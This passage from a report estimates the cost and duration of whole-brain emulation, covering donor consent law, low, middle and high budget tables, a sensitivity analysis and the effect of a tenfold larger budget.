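That is probably optimistic, because most expansion methods work on slices no more than 0.1 mm thick. Cutting each block into 20 slices would multiply the handling by 20 unless technicians used wider slices. The middle case assumes slices 2 mm wide and 0.05 mm thick, which makes 6 million slices in all. If each slice takes four hours of work across six rounds of labeling, the total is 12,000 person-years, or 2,400 technicians during a five-year scan (own calculation).

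### Finding a donor

For a generic emulation, the existing rules on brain donation might be nearly enough. In many countries, adults can agree in writing to leave their brains to research, and in the United States relatives can often give permission after a death. The main US federal rules on human research define a human subject as a living person, so they cover anything done while the donor is alive, such as brain recordings, but generally not the scan.

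However, someone who agrees to let scientists study their brain tissue may not have agreed to let them run a working model of it. Even a generic emulation might keep some of the donor's memories. The program should ask separately for permission to run, copy and share the model, and should say what will happen if the model seems to suffer or to remember being the donor. It could settle these terms during the animal stages so that they don't delay the scan.

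A personal emulation is harder because the scan destroys the brain, and the best preservation starts at or before the moment of death. In almost any country, killing a healthy volunteer would be homicide, even with consent. A terminally ill person who has chosen a legal assisted death is a more realistic donor. Canada, Belgium and the Netherlands already allow organ donation after assisted death, which is a precedent for having a team ready nearby. But preserving the brain before the heart stops would itself cause the death, and would probably require a new law.

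### The budget

The table lists the assumptions behind the three budgets. Most unit costs come from the projects and estimates already described, but the author chose among them.

| Assumption | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microscope speed | LICONN sharpness at ExA-SPIM speed | Same | LICONN as demonstrated |
| Rounds of imaging | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| Scope-years | 16,000 | 96,000 | 2.7 million |
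| Microscopes, at $300,000 each | 5,300 | 19,200 | 270,000 |
| Tissue pieces, and hours of work on each | 1.2 million, 1.5 hours | 6 million, 4 hours | 24 million, 2.5 hours |
| Images kept | Compressed gray | Also coarse protein labels, and gray originals for three months | Also all gray originals, on tape |
| Fall in computing cost of tracing from Wellcome's price | 100-fold | 32-fold | 10-fold |
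| Proofreading, in person-years | 90,000 | 430,000 | 2.9 million |
| Measurements on lab-grown neurons | 1 million, $100 each | 50 million, $100 each | 270 million, $100 each |
| Emulations run at once for fitting and tests | 2, for 3 years | 5, for 4 years | 5, for 7 years |
| H100 chips per emulation | 10,000 | 40,000 | 208,000 |
| Core staff | 2,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Animals | Fly or fish, mouse | Also a second mouse and a marmoset | Also a second mouse and a macaque |
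| Contingency | 20% | 60% | A second human scan |

The budgets also share some simpler assumptions. Buildings cost as much as the microscopes in them, and five years of maintenance costs that much again. Servers and backups double the cost of hard drives, and H100 chips cost $2 an hour. Core staff, who develop the methods and run the program, cost $200,000 each per year. Technicians cost $100,000 each per year, and their supplies cost the same. Proofreaders cost $35 an hour, or $70,000 a year. The person-years of proofreading come from three of the estimates for PATHFINDER, assuming that better networks cut the work by a further factor of 20, 10 or 3.

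| Billions of dollars | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microscopes and buildings | 4 | 17 | 324 |
| Tissue work | 0.2 | 2 | 6 |
| Storage | 0.7 | 6 | 16 |
| Computing for tracing | 19 | 60 | 190 |
| Proofreading | 6 | 30 | 200 |
| Experiments on neurons | 0.1 | 5 | 27 |
| Computing for the emulation | 1 | 14 | 128 |
| Animal stages | 1 | 8 | 85 |
| Core staff | 6 | 28 | 70 |
| Contingency | 8 | 102 | 783 |
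| Total | 46 | 272 | 1,829 |

The recordings in the animal stages are affordable. Schons estimates that an hour of recorded neural activity costs thousands to tens of thousands of dollars, so 10,000 hours at $10,000 each would cost $100 million (own calculation).

In the high case, electron microscopes would cost $304 billion over ten years at $4 million each (own calculation). That is about as much as the slow expansion microscopes, but electron microscopes would show far fewer proteins. The 60% contingency is the average overrun that Flyvbjerg found for aerospace projects. The high case repeats the human scan instead of adding a percentage for contingency, because its prices are already pessimistic.

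The middle total is well above Schons's tens of billions, mainly because it assumes tracing prices close to today's and adds a large contingency. It is about half of davidad's $500 billion. The duration is several years longer than Schons expects and ten years shorter than the median in Sandberg's 2014 model. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) gets far higher costs by extrapolating from today's methods. It scales up the Wellcome plan and estimates $20 trillion to $59 trillion for a human connectome and $1.5 trillion to $4.3 trillion for a macaque one. Most of the cost in both estimates is for proofreading by hand.

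The budget for a connectome alone leaves out the experiments on neurons and the computers to run an emulation. It covers just one round of imaging, and the only animal included is a mouse. These cuts lower the middle-case total to $190 billion. The saving is limited because tracing costs the same as it would for a full emulation.

### A second brain

Once the plant exists, a second generic brain would cost about $137 billion in the middle case, half as much as the first (own calculation, with a 20% contingency). The program wouldn't have to repeat the animal stages or buy more microscopes, but it would have to pay for tracing again. If the extra accuracy needed for a personal emulation doubled the proofreading, the second brain would cost $173 billion. The table of totals adds this amount to the cost of the generic emulation to include a personal one.

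Schons expects later human connectomes to cost tens of billions of dollars. That is possible if tracing gets much cheaper, which seems likely once the networks have trained on proofreaders' corrections from the first brain. If computing and proofreading both became ten times cheaper, a second generic brain would cost about $40 billion (own calculation).

### Which assumptions matter most?

The next table shows the middle case for a generic emulation with one budget line at a time changed to its low or high value (own calculations).

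| Line changed | Total with low value | Total with high value |
|---|---|---|
| Microscopes and buildings | $251 billion | $763 billion |
| Proofreading | $234 billion | $544 billion |
| Computing for tracing | $206 billion | $480 billion |
| Computing for the emulation | $251 billion | $454 billion |
| Animal stages | $261 billion | $395 billion |
| Experiments on neurons | $264 billion | $307 billion |
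| Storage | $264 billion | $288 billion |

The biggest risk is that nobody builds a fast, sharp microscope for expanded tissue. If somebody does, making it cheaper hardly matters. The biggest possible saving is in the computing for tracing, and it could be larger than the table shows. According to the LessWrong post, this computing should cost little compared with the microscopes, which for a single round of imaging would mean less than a few billion dollars. The middle total would then fall to about $180 billion (own calculation, with $3 billion for this line). The trial of PATHFINDER on a cubic millimeter of human cortex could also measure this cost.

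The stricter reading of frozen AI would add more to the cost than anything in the table. It would require up to 36 million person-years of proofreading, which would raise the total to as much as $4.2 trillion (own calculation).

The duration depends on different assumptions than the cost does. A failed human scan would extend the middle case from 28 years to 39, and a ten-year scan would extend it to 33. The program would finish in 25 years if the first mouse emulation worked, and in 26 if the fly or fish took three years instead of five (own calculations). The experiments on neurons are a small part of the budget, but they could cause the longest delays, because a missing rule about how neurons behave is the most likely reason for a mouse or human emulation to fail.

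### Would ten times the money help?

With $2.7 trillion instead of $270 billion, the middle case would take about 19 years instead of 28 (own calculation). The time savings would come from these changes:

- More teams and animals shorten the fly or fish stage from five years to four.
- The program scans five mice at once, each with different labels, so one failure doesn't cost another three years.
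- It builds three kinds of plant early and uses whichever suits the labels that work. The human scan then waits three years for the marmoset instead of four for the plant.
- With 48,000 microscopes, the human scan takes two years instead of five.
- More computers and proofreaders finish the tracing one year after the scan instead of two.

Finishing the model and testing it would still take four years. The program would also need about 143,000 proofreaders at once instead of 61,000 (own calculation). Recruiting them might be harder than raising the money.

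These changes would cost roughly $130 billion (own calculation), far less than the $2.7 trillion available. That includes about $17 billion for the extra microscopes and their buildings, $58 billion for the two spare plants, $7.5 billion for the three extra mice, and the same 60% contingency. Increasing the budget by about half would therefore save nearly all of the nine years, and the program would have little use for the rest of the money.
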